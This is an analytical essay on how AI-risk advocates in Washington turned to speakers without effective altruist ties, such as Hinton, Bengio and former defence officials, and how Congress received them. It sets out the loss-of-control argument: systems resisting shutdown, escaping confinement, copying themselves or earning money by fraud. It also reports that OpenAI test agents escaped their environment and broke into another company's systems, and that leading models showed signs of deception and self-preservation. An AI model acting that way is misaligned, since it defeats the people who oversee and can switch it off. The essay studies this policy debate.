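# Messengers without effective altruist ties in the Washington debate on AI risk

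## Why AI risk advocates looked for speakers outside effective altruism

Since 2023, groups that warn of people losing control of advanced artificial intelligence have increasingly relied on prize-winning scientists, former defence officials, religious leaders and populist Republicans to deliver the warning in Washington. This is partly because much of the money for the groups' early work came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and opponents of AI regulation began responding to the warning by pointing to those donors. They also use "doomer" as an insult for anyone who warns that AI could cause human extinction.

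### How a charity movement came to pay for AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) began with global poverty. The philosopher Peter Singer had argued in a 1972 essay that people in rich countries should give far more to relieve suffering abroad. Singer recalls in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that a small group of Oxford students took up his argument and found that some charities do hundreds of times more good than others for the same money. Forlini (2026) writes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that in 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

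EA donors moved from malaria to AI because of their method, which is to try to choose the right cause before choosing a charity within it. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving (2025), called Open Philanthropy until November of that year, compares causes on importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help). A risk that might kill everyone scores very high on importance, and few others funded AI safety when Open Philanthropy began to do so in 2015. The grantmaker also argues that AI companies will spend too little on safety because they collect the rewards of more capable systems at once, while the risks are uncertain and fall largely on other people.

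Some effective altruists, called "longtermists", go further and hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, as Scribner (2026) explains in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. On that view, extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive because it also prevents future generations from existing.

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who have given over $4 billion through it to all causes. Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, is another large donor to AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried was also one until his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. He was later convicted of fraud. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, points out in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that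 global health and development has for years received much more of effective altruism's money than AI has. But AI safety was a tiny field, so a modest share of a very large fortune was enough to dominate it.

### The loss-of-control argument

Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. The case for worrying about it goes roughly like this:

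1. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they may succeed.
2. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody has a reliable way to check that a trained system has the aims its makers wanted.
3. For almost any aim, it helps to keep running and to have more money, computers and access. A capable system with the wrong aim would therefore tend to resist being switched off, even if no one built it to.
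4. If the system is also better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, their attempts to stop it may fail. At worst everyone dies.
5. Companies and countries that are racing each other have reason to press ahead before anyone has fixed the problem of aims.

Critics reject different parts of the argument. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told VentureBeat that he saw no existential threat in today's kind of language model and did not expect true general intelligence soon. President Trump rejects the entire argument, and said in September 2026, "The whole thing is a hoax." David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, has been more careful at times. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him in May 2025 calling superintelligence beyond human control a legitimate worry, but complaining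 that people were hyping that worry far past the evidence.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. The incident adds some evidence on whether developers can restrain what they build, but it doesn't settle whether superintelligence is coming or whether a system would ever hold out against people determined to shut it down.

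The argument is specifically about AI escaping human control. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus is in full control of the chatbot, and job losses, biased software and harm to children can all happen with AI that does exactly what its owners want. These dangers call for different remedies from loss of control. Someone who accepts the five steps will ask for things like slower development, or pre-release testing of frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) for signs that they could evade their operators.

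### Funded fellows and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In autumn 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology experts working in government and think tanks. Horizon had more than a dozen AI fellows in place. Each of the three lieutenants on AI legislation to Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing regime for advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

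The critics Bordelon cited had different concerns. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms AI was already doing, and that licences would entrench the biggest companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had links to Moskovitz's money. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, objected to the arm's-length arrangement. "There should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from," he said. Raji and her allies wanted Congress to regulate AI, but they complained that EA money was steering it towards the wrong rules.

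Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that the funder had no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not select fellows for belief in long-term AI risk. Both pointed to other nonprofits that pay for congressional fellows, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Levine also argued that licensing rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies, not start-ups.

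Federal law does let nonprofits pay fellows, and Congress was short of staff who understood the technology, as critics of the network agreed. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity. Horizon had been accused of hiding its patron, yet Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its budget still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much the funder had spent on fellows since the first grant.

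People who took AI risk seriously began to distance themselves from effective altruism. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that officials had been working on AI long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists'" arrived in Washington. He added that his company had taken no venture capital or philanthropic money.

Sacks revived the charge from the other side of politics in November 2025. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in a post on X he blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion campaign by EA billionaires. He drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their funding to a handful of donors. Sacks also cited polling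 in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential and also posed unprecedented risks, and said leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that some rich people's belief in a risk is no argument against it. He added that most people don't share the billionaires' fears about AI and worry instead about cheating, bias and losing their jobs.

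Adelstein seems right on both counts, and Sacks's version has other problems. Weiss-Blatt's billion is money spent to study or reduce existential risk, including technical research as well as advocacy, so it is not a publicity budget. Chinese and American opinion could also differ for many reasons. Still, nobody in the exchange denied that the funding was concentrated, and Coefficient Giving itself takes credit for having "jumpstarted" the field. Adelstein's remark about jobs and cheating is also awkward for the advocates, because people who dislike AI for those reasons do not necessarily support action on loss of control.

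Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving about a week after Roytburg's article. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director describes starting a review of the group's public image on joining in the summer of 2024, and attributes the change to the group's work with many donors. The review's early start makes it less likely that the new name was a retreat prompted by the article.

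By September 2026 the line of attack had become close to government policy. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. A Trump political adviser wrote in a memo circulating in the White House that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline", according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

### New words or new people

Advocates could respond by changing their vocabulary or by changing who spoke. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, was sceptical of new vocabulary. In a passage that one of his readers quotes, Leicht imagines Paul, "head of AI security", warning Congress about loss of control. People soon notice that Paul closely resembles Saul, "head of AI safety", a familiar figure from the previous few years, and Paul needs to be ready to explain the difference when they ask.

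A general, a pastor or a Nobel laureate does not have Paul's problem, but the effective altruist label does not fully explain why advocates looked for such people. Advocates had mostly worked from within, taking jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". Its successes included President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump then rescinded. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, judged the approach "disconnected from broader public energy". An organiser who looks for evangelicals might be hiding a donor or might just want more supporters, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

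Some people within AI safety also doubted the strategy. According to Transformer, Leicht argued that a popular movement would probably succumb to "reductive overtones" and end up with misguided proposals. Opponents can find prestigious speakers of their own. Another of Leicht's readers cited the nuclear test ban debate of the 1950s, in which scientists who used their expertise to argue for a ban faced equally credentialed scientists who opposed it. The ban's supporters came out looking less like objective experts.

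### Who exactly is tied to whom

Critics often treat any connection to EA as equivalent to any other. It helps to sort them:

- A **funding tie** is money from EA donors.
- An **organisational tie** runs through the group that employs the speaker or recruited them.
- A **personal tie** is professed membership of the movement.

Anthropic's leaders show that one kind of tie can exist without another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, says he is not a member, and his sister Daniela, the president, says she doesn't identify with the term. By their own account, then, neither has a personal tie. But the company has a funding tie, because Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in it in 2021. Daniela Amodei is also married to Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Marriage isn't one of the three kinds of tie, although the White House memo's author counted it as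 part of "The Anthropic knot".

An open letter has both signatories and an organiser, and it is easy to check only one of them for ties to effective altruism (EA). In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One signatory was Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had recently left Google. He had made his name in universities decades before EA existed and had no ties to it. CAIS had several. Open Philanthropy had granted it $5.2 million months earlier, according to Bordelon. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the movement, cites NBC News as reporting that the total later exceeded $12 million and that CAIS staff founded Humans First, a group aimed at conservatives. A critic could therefore truthfully say that EA money supported the people who collected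 the signatures, even though Hinton could truthfully say that the money had nothing to do with why he signed.

Opponents have become practised at investigating who is behind public statements on AI risk. When about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the government to slow the automation of AI development, The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* targeted the two nonprofits that had helped organise it, even citing the EA forum account one leader had held since 2015. The Review is a partisan student paper and makes mistakes (it names Tallinn, rather than Max Tegmark, as leader of the Future of Life Institute). It is fair to ask who organised a letter, but the answer doesn't show whether the signatories meant what they signed.

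### Two tests for an outside messenger

An outside messenger is someone who publicly argues that AI is dangerous and made their reputation outside effective altruism. Whether sending one works depends on how success is defined, and two tests apply to every case.

The first concerns how far being called an effective altruist or a doomer leads officials to discount an argument or avoid the people who make it. One sign is whether opponents still used the label against the speaker or the organisers. Another is whether officials who had kept away now engaged, for example by taking a meeting or sponsoring a bill. Engagement should probably count for more, because calling someone a doomer is easy and opponents may keep doing it long after officials have stopped caring.

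Lawmakers' engagement is an imperfect measure of a messenger's effect, because events can also make lawmakers more willing to meet. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is far from a new messenger, and he used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. After the OpenAI agents' break-in and the resignation of an Anthropic employee who warned of extinction, a meeting he had planned with one representative drew about six, according to a magazine report quoted in the blogger Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Meetings that outside messengers got after July 2026 are therefore weaker evidence that the choice of messenger mattered than earlier meetings are.

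The second test is for dilution, which occurs when new speakers weaken, replace or drop the claim that people could lose control of AI, or the demands that follow from it. The test covers both whether a speaker still makes the claim and whether the speaker's demands still address it. A senator might warn of machines escaping human control but ask only for age limits on chatbots, which would not address that danger. Conversely, someone who never mentions loss of control may call for mandatory testing before release because of bioweapons. Depending on what the testers look for, the resulting law could also catch a system that evades its operators.

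## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as scientific witnesses

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped to invent the technology they now warn about. Both worked for decades on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, including through years when most AI researchers preferred other methods. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. The two men shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Opponents can dispute their predictions, but it is much harder to argue that they don't understand the technology or that they learned to care about AI from effective altruism, a charity movement that began in Oxford.

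Hinton also left his job at Google in May 2023, after ten years there, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about how his words affected the company. He said that Google had acted responsibly and that at 75 he was ready to retire anyway, so the common account of his departure as a protest resignation is wrong. Still, after leaving he had no employer with a stake in what he said.

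### The extinction statement

Later that month, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released a one-sentence statement with Hinton listed first among the signatories. It calls on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction or call for a particular policy, so someone who feared only AI-designed viruses could sign it as readily as someone who feared losing control of AI.

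The vagueness of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* helped it serve its purpose. The page that hosts the statement explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text could show how many experts shared that concern. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, the organisers wrote that they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in politics without looking like cranks. Scientists were essential to that because critics had dismissed the idea partly for its lack of mainstream scientific support, as the Center recalled in a 2025 newsletter.

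The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a warning from "Top AI Scientists" in its headline. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories, followed by the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list labels each signatory as either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic count as scientists, while Sam Altman of OpenAI does not.

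Some newspapers still put the executives first. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* opened with a group of industry leaders warning about a technology they were building, and mentioned Hinton and Bengio after the three chief executives. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is understandable, because a company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. It makes little sense when applied to Hinton, who had retired, or Bengio, a university professor. But they had signed alongside the executives, which made their independence less clear to readers.

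### What Bengio told the Senate

Bengio set out the loss-of-control argument at much greater length two months later, when he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 25 July 2023. He appeared alongside Amodei and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has worked for a decade on how people could keep control of machines more powerful than themselves.

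*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) compares giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract. No company can list every circumstance in a contract, so a supplier can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. Nobody knows how to give an AI system a goal without similar loopholes. This leads Bengio to the familiar worry that a capable system would resist being switched off, and he adds that a developer might even give a system the goal of survival deliberately. He admits that this might sound like science fiction, but calls it "sound and real computer science" and says it could happen within a few years.

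Bengio doubted that engineers could find and close the loopholes in time. He said people tend to fix a loophole only after something has exploited it. That is tolerable when a chatbot insults its users, but he argued that with a superhuman system there may be only a few chances to get it right.

Bengio also addressed how software could hurt anyone. He asked whether it would be impossible for a superhuman system with internet access and a bank account to copy itself onto other computers, earn money by fraud, or pay people to do things for it. Posing these scenarios as questions puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks such a system is safe, but it doesn't show that any of them is likely. Bengio acknowledged a lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks.

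He asked the senators for three things:

- Binding regulation, with licences for developers, independent audits and limits on systems whose risks are unacceptable.
- Much more research on AI safety, backed by at least as much money as the world spends on making AI more capable.
- Research on defences against "rogue AIs", in secure laboratories spread over several countries, in case one of the governments involved stopped being democratic.

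In the written version, he went further and proposed using criminal law against AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and an international treaty with a UN agency like the one for atomic energy. He also suggested strict rules or bans on very advanced systems built with methods that can produce unplanned goals, until there was clear evidence of safety. His example of such a method was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Companies have since made it a standard part of training their leading models.

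Bengio also mentioned biased loan decisions and fake videos, but he focused on loss of control, and several of his demands addressed it directly.

### How the senators responded

Four senators spoke at the hearing, and only the chairman, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, engaged with loss of control. He opened by describing a device that resists any attempt to turn it off (Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He wanted an agency that would write rules and fund countermeasures. But he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," because a gold rush was under way.

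Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, was worried about Google, Microsoft and Meta controlling AI. He called a world run by two or three such companies "the true nightmare". He also asked about chips from Taiwan and about Kenyan contractors who had earned as little as $1.46 an hour screening violent text for OpenAI. Marsha Blackburn, also a Republican, spoke about privacy and about Nashville musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, focused on faked election videos and telephone scams. When she asked Bengio about a law to protect people's likenesses, he said that counterfeiting a person should carry penalties at least as heavy as counterfeiting money.

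Senators from both parties were friendly to the witnesses. Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do immediately, and all four senators wanted it to act. Nobody called the witnesses doomers or mentioned effective altruism, even though Dustin Moskovitz had helped finance Amodei's company, Anthropic. Hawley questioned Amodei closely about Anthropic's investors, but he was concerned about Google, not Moskovitz.

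Bengio's standing may have helped one weak claim go unquestioned. When Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures were feasible, Bengio said that by his calculations the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely. He didn't explain the calculations, and it is hard to see what data he could have used. A less eminent witness would probably have been asked about the figure, but Blumenthal thanked Bengio and moved on to Russell.

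In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law requiring an independent body to license the developers of advanced models, but Congress never enacted it. Bengio deserves little credit for the outline, since Blumenthal had listed licensing and outside audits among the emerging points of agreement in his opening remarks, before any witness had spoken.

That December Bengio submitted a *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Another participant was Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had been warning about superintelligence long before ChatGPT. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) thanked two Democratic and two Republican senators for inviting him. He came to argue that people should expect to lose control of very capable AI.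 Since his group could bring that argument to the Senate without a Turing Award, a friendly hearing for Bengio in 2023 is weak evidence that his prestige overcame any resistance.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. More than a hundred experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. It covers many risks, including loss of control, and recommends no specific policies. According to the report, current systems lack the abilities that loss of control would require, but they are getting better at some of them, such as working without supervision, and experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

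Bengio is much blunter when he speaks for himself. In 2023 he told the Senate that there was a significant probability of superhuman AI within a few years, and that governments should ban powerful systems that are not convincingly safe. By September 2026, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, he was saying that he wanted his children and grandchildren to have a future.

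He can consistently hold both positions. As chair, he has to report the panel's disagreements, and he may think that the more worried experts are right. A cautious official can use the report to cite loss of control as a respectable scientific concern without quoting an advocate, while a sceptical one can point out that even Bengio's panel did not think current systems were capable of it. (The panel wrote that before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July.) By the test for dilution, the report keeps the claim in a milder form and, because of the kind of document it is, omits the demands.

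### Who organised and who paid

Neither man presents himself as an effective altruist, so neither has a personal tie to the movement. Their organisational ties are mostly loose. CAIS, which Open Philanthropy has funded, collected their signatures in 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected them for the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Open Philanthropy's grants database also lists $626,000 in general support for FLI from 2017 to 2020.

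Bengio testified at the invitation of a Senate subcommittee, not an advocacy group. In his written testimony, he thanks 20 people for their comments, including Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. Blumenthal's office also had a fellow from the Horizon Institute by that autumn. Commenting on a draft is far from writing it, and having a fellow on the staff doesn't show that the fellow chose the witnesses, though a determined critic could still cite both as links to effective altruism. Hinton, who briefed senators himself in September 2026, has ties only through organisers. He has no organisation comparable to Bengio's that needs donors.

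In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build what it calls Scientist AI. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own, unlike the agents most companies are working on, which pursue goals and take actions. It would explain things and estimate probabilities, and it could be used to check what companies' agents are about to do.

Waters (2025), in *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, reported that LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, FLI, Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, the research funder of former Google chairman Eric Schmidt. This is a funding tie to effective altruism. It was easy to miss because PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* named the other three backers and left out Open Philanthropy.

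The mix of donors has changed a lot since then. In August 2025 LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, bringing its total raised to over $35 million. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. TVN24 reports C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. If the governments pay anything near that, their share will be several times larger than everything LawZero had raised by August 2025, and calling it EA-funded will be accurate only for its first year.

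Government money raises questions too. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* repeats LawZero's explanation that it chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. That is awkward for an organisation about to depend on two governments. The Canadian ministers who announced the money talked mainly about jobs and national control over AI. Their German colleague mentioned "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents", but he too ended with technological sovereignty.

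The dates suggest that none of this money explains Bengio's beliefs, since he signed the extinction statement and testified two years before LawZero existed. Open Philanthropy had given $2.4 million for safety research at his Montreal institute in 2017, but he made no public case about extinction in the years that followed, and that grant is a poor explanation for a change of mind in 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Bengio has a more serious conflict of interest that has little to do with effective altruism. He now raises money to solve the problem he warns about, so LawZero does better when people find the warning convincing. Many scientists who testify about their own field are in that position, and officials should know this when they listen to him.

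### The third laureate disagrees

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same body of work, and he thinks their fears are badly mistaken. In 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement, as CAIS pointed out in its press release. If the prize makes Hinton and Bengio authoritative on loss of control, it makes LeCun authoritative too, and a two-to-one majority doesn't settle a scientific question. All three won the prize for making neural networks work, which is a different skill from forecasting what future machines will do.

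LeCun argues that humans seek power because evolution made them a social species that competes for rank, and that a machine could be very clever without that urge. He says engineers will choose its objectives, build in limits and correct their early mistakes, much as they made jet engines reliable through years of testing and redesign. He also doubts that the current kind of language model will lead to human-level intelligence.

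His employer had a commercial interest in light regulation, so an argument from funding would count against him at least as much as against Bengio. It would be a poor argument in both cases, because his reasons and theirs should be judged on their merits.

Hinton and Bengio say they changed their minds because of what they saw the technology do. Hinton had expected human-level AI to take 30 to 50 years or longer, but by 2023 he had come to think that digital systems have an advantage over brains. As Bengio's testimony summarises the argument, many connected computers can learn from different material at the same time and pool the results, and anyone can copy the finished system exactly. People learn individually, and most of what they know is lost when they die. Bengio had thought human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away, but after ChatGPT surprised him, he shortened his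 estimate to between a few years and a couple of decades. He worried that the short end of that range left less time than scientists and governments would probably need to prepare.

It counts in Hinton and Bengio's favour that their new view was unwelcome to them, since it meant their life's work might end in disaster. But their reasons for it are mainly reasons to expect very capable AI sooner, and LeCun could accept a good part of them. Bengio told the Senate that LeCun shared his revised time range and agreed that some ingredients of reasoning were still missing. If that was accurate, the disagreement in 2023 was less about dates than about whether a very capable system would resist correction, and whether people could fix their mistakes as they went along.

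Bengio has since pointed to newer evidence on that question, saying that he founded LawZero because leading models were showing signs of deception, hacking and self-preservation. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is harder to dismiss than most laboratory findings because the agents got into a real company's systems. LeCun's side can argue that people found the fault and contained it, which is how engineering is supposed to work. Bengio's side can reply that they found it only after the agents had used it, and that these agents were not superhuman.

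An official who can't judge the technical argument still has to decide what to do. In his testimony, Bengio quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said that if experts disagreed this much about whether a plane would land safely, nobody would let it take off. The comparison shows why disagreement among laureates shouldn't reassure anyone. But it also assumes that little is lost by keeping the plane on the ground, and people who expect AI to cure diseases don't accept that. It would work better as an argument for inspecting the plane, and all three witnesses in July 2023 supported independent testing.

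## Former defence and security officials

In March 2025, Jim Mitre, a vice-president of the think tank RAND, warned a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee that an AI system might resist being turned off, citing Bengio's Senate testimony in a footnote. Mitre had come to the subject through the Pentagon, where, according to the speaker's biography in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he worked on strategy and planning for over a decade.

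Former defence officials have an advantage over scientists as messengers on AI risk because they can ask Congress to take loss of control seriously without claiming to know how likely it is. Bengio had to persuade senators that a rogue AI was likely enough to worry about. Defence planners routinely prepare for things they don't expect to happen, such as a surprise nuclear attack, and nobody calls them doomers for it.

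### Mitre's five problems

Mitre's subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide variety of mental tasks. He called its arrival uncertain but plausible. In his written testimony, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, described five ways it could endanger the country:

- A sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't hit back.
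- A slower shift of military power towards whichever countries make the best use of AGI.
- Non-experts who use AGI as a tutor in building dangerous weapons.
- "Artificial entities", AI systems that act independently of any government or company.
- Instability, as countries racing for AGI misread each other and perhaps start a war.

The fourth includes loss of control. Mitre imagined an AGI with advanced programming skills that breaks out of its confinement and acts across the internet. It might be misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its designers or operators did not intend. In the extreme case, pursuing its objectives would give it a reason to resist being turned off, a point footnoted to Bengio.

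*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, shows that Mitre told the senators an AGI could have agency beyond human control but left out misalignment and resistance to shutdown. Only two senators were present, the chairman Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat. The full version was available in writing, and The Washington Times (2025) quoted most of it, but the newspaper led with wonder weapons and put resistance to shutdown much further down.

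Rounds accepted that there were dangers, but said in his first question that "we can't slow down on the development of AI" because competitors would pull ahead. Mitre agreed that America should stay in front. He said the government should understand what private companies are building, experiment with military uses, and prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control or China unexpectedly getting ahead.

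Rounds then asked Dan Tadross, of Scale AI, to explain "agentic warfare". Tadross described AI agents that take over much of a military staff's routine work while people supervise. The hearing had moved directly from the possibility of losing control of AI to the benefits of giving it more autonomy, and neither senator remarked on the shift.

Rosen asked how to write guardrails that wouldn't stifle innovation. Mitre recommended testing what new models could do in cyberattacks or to help someone design a bioweapon, but he left it to the government to decide whether regulation should follow. Later, in a discussion of weapons, he mentioned kill switches and ways to cut off a model that escaped its confinement. Rosen said that a computer might not care much about the people living on the ground. She called this a philosophical question and said she didn't expect an answer that day.

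Mitre put the loss-of-control claim in writing without softening it, so the claim survives the test for dilution. His demands are much weaker than Bengio's, because none of them would stop a company from building the system Mitre described. Still, a government is better off with a plan for loss of control than without one, and Mitre was addressing a subcommittee that oversees the military's work in cyberspace and cannot license AI companies.

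### Beall's two races

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's former head of AI policy, went further three months later, before the House committee on competition with China. He helped launch the department's Joint AI Center and later co-founded Gladstone AI, a consulting firm. He now runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group. The other witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

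Beall's main point to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party was that leading is safe in only one of two AI races, although the hearing's full title included the words "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he describes an ordinary contest with China for commercial and military advantage, and a separate race towards superintelligence. The second race sets "humanity against time", he says, because people may lose control of whatever they build. He also told the members that the country could not afford to be either techno-optimists or doomers, which distanced him from the doomer label before anyone could apply it to him.

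The written statement by Beall (2025) is blunter. It says that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that the United States may need a treaty with China. When he spoke, Beall left out that line and the word "treaty". He proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, and added that he was not suggesting the two countries become friends.

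Some of his other changes improved the argument. When he spoke, he left out the written claim that Nobel laureates and eminent computer scientists were warning "in unison", which Yann LeCun's dissent shows to be false. He also added the request that bears most directly on loss of control, for a classified programme to test AI systems both for that risk and for their usefulness as weapons.

The written statement warns of superintelligence "in the wrong hands or without guardrails", which covers a system that nobody controls. The transcript has "and" instead of "or", which limits the warning to an enemy with an unsafe system. The change may have been a slip of the tongue, but a member who wanted to hear a warning about China could easily have heard one.

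Beall grouped his requests under three verbs. "Protect" meant keeping American chips and models from China, and he cited an estimate that smugglers had brought about 100,000 advanced chips into the country the previous year. "Promote" meant deregulation, exports and faster military adoption. Only "prepare", which contained the testing programme and the talks with Beijing, addressed superintelligence.

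Most members asked him about the first race, raising chip smuggling, foreign data centres and espionage. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. He then worried that safety and speed were conflicting values. Clark replied that seat belts and airbags had helped sell cars. Mahnken agreed with Johnson that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, and doubted that anyone in China was having the same conversation.

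Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, understood the second race best. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether such a loss of control in any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers.

The exchange with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, shows how easily the two races merge. Moran asked for the red line that "we cannot allow the Chinese" to cross. Beall named a system that could take charge of its own development and build its successors. He said the danger started there, and that the government had to start testing at that point. His line would apply equally to American and Chinese companies. Moran said he absolutely agreed, and then said that America had to win the race.

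Beall got several members to engage with the subject, and nobody at the hearing dismissed him. But he was reinforcing a concern that at least one leading member already had. Before any witness spoke, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had raised loss of control, shown a clip of the rogue machines in *The Matrix*, and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values.

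People in AI safety recognised the argument as their own. Peter Wildeford, whose summary of the hearing appears in Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, listed Beall's "humanity against time" as one of the three challenges the hearing revealed.

### How the argument changes in translation

Mitre and Beall both start from the scientists' argument and restate it for people whose job is to protect a state. The translation goes roughly like this:

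1. Nobody can reliably check what a trained system is aiming at. For a security official, this becomes a gap in the government's knowledge. Private companies build the technology, so it could take Washington by surprise. The remedies are classified testing and regular talks between companies and officials with security clearances.
2. A system that pursues aims of its own becomes a hostile actor, somewhat like an enemy state or a terrorist group. The remedies are contingency plans, kill switches and ways to cut the system off from networks.
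3. The system's abilities become weapons. Beall told the House committee about ruined electricity grids, incurable viruses and empty bank accounts. The remedies are sturdier infrastructure and tighter control over chips and models.
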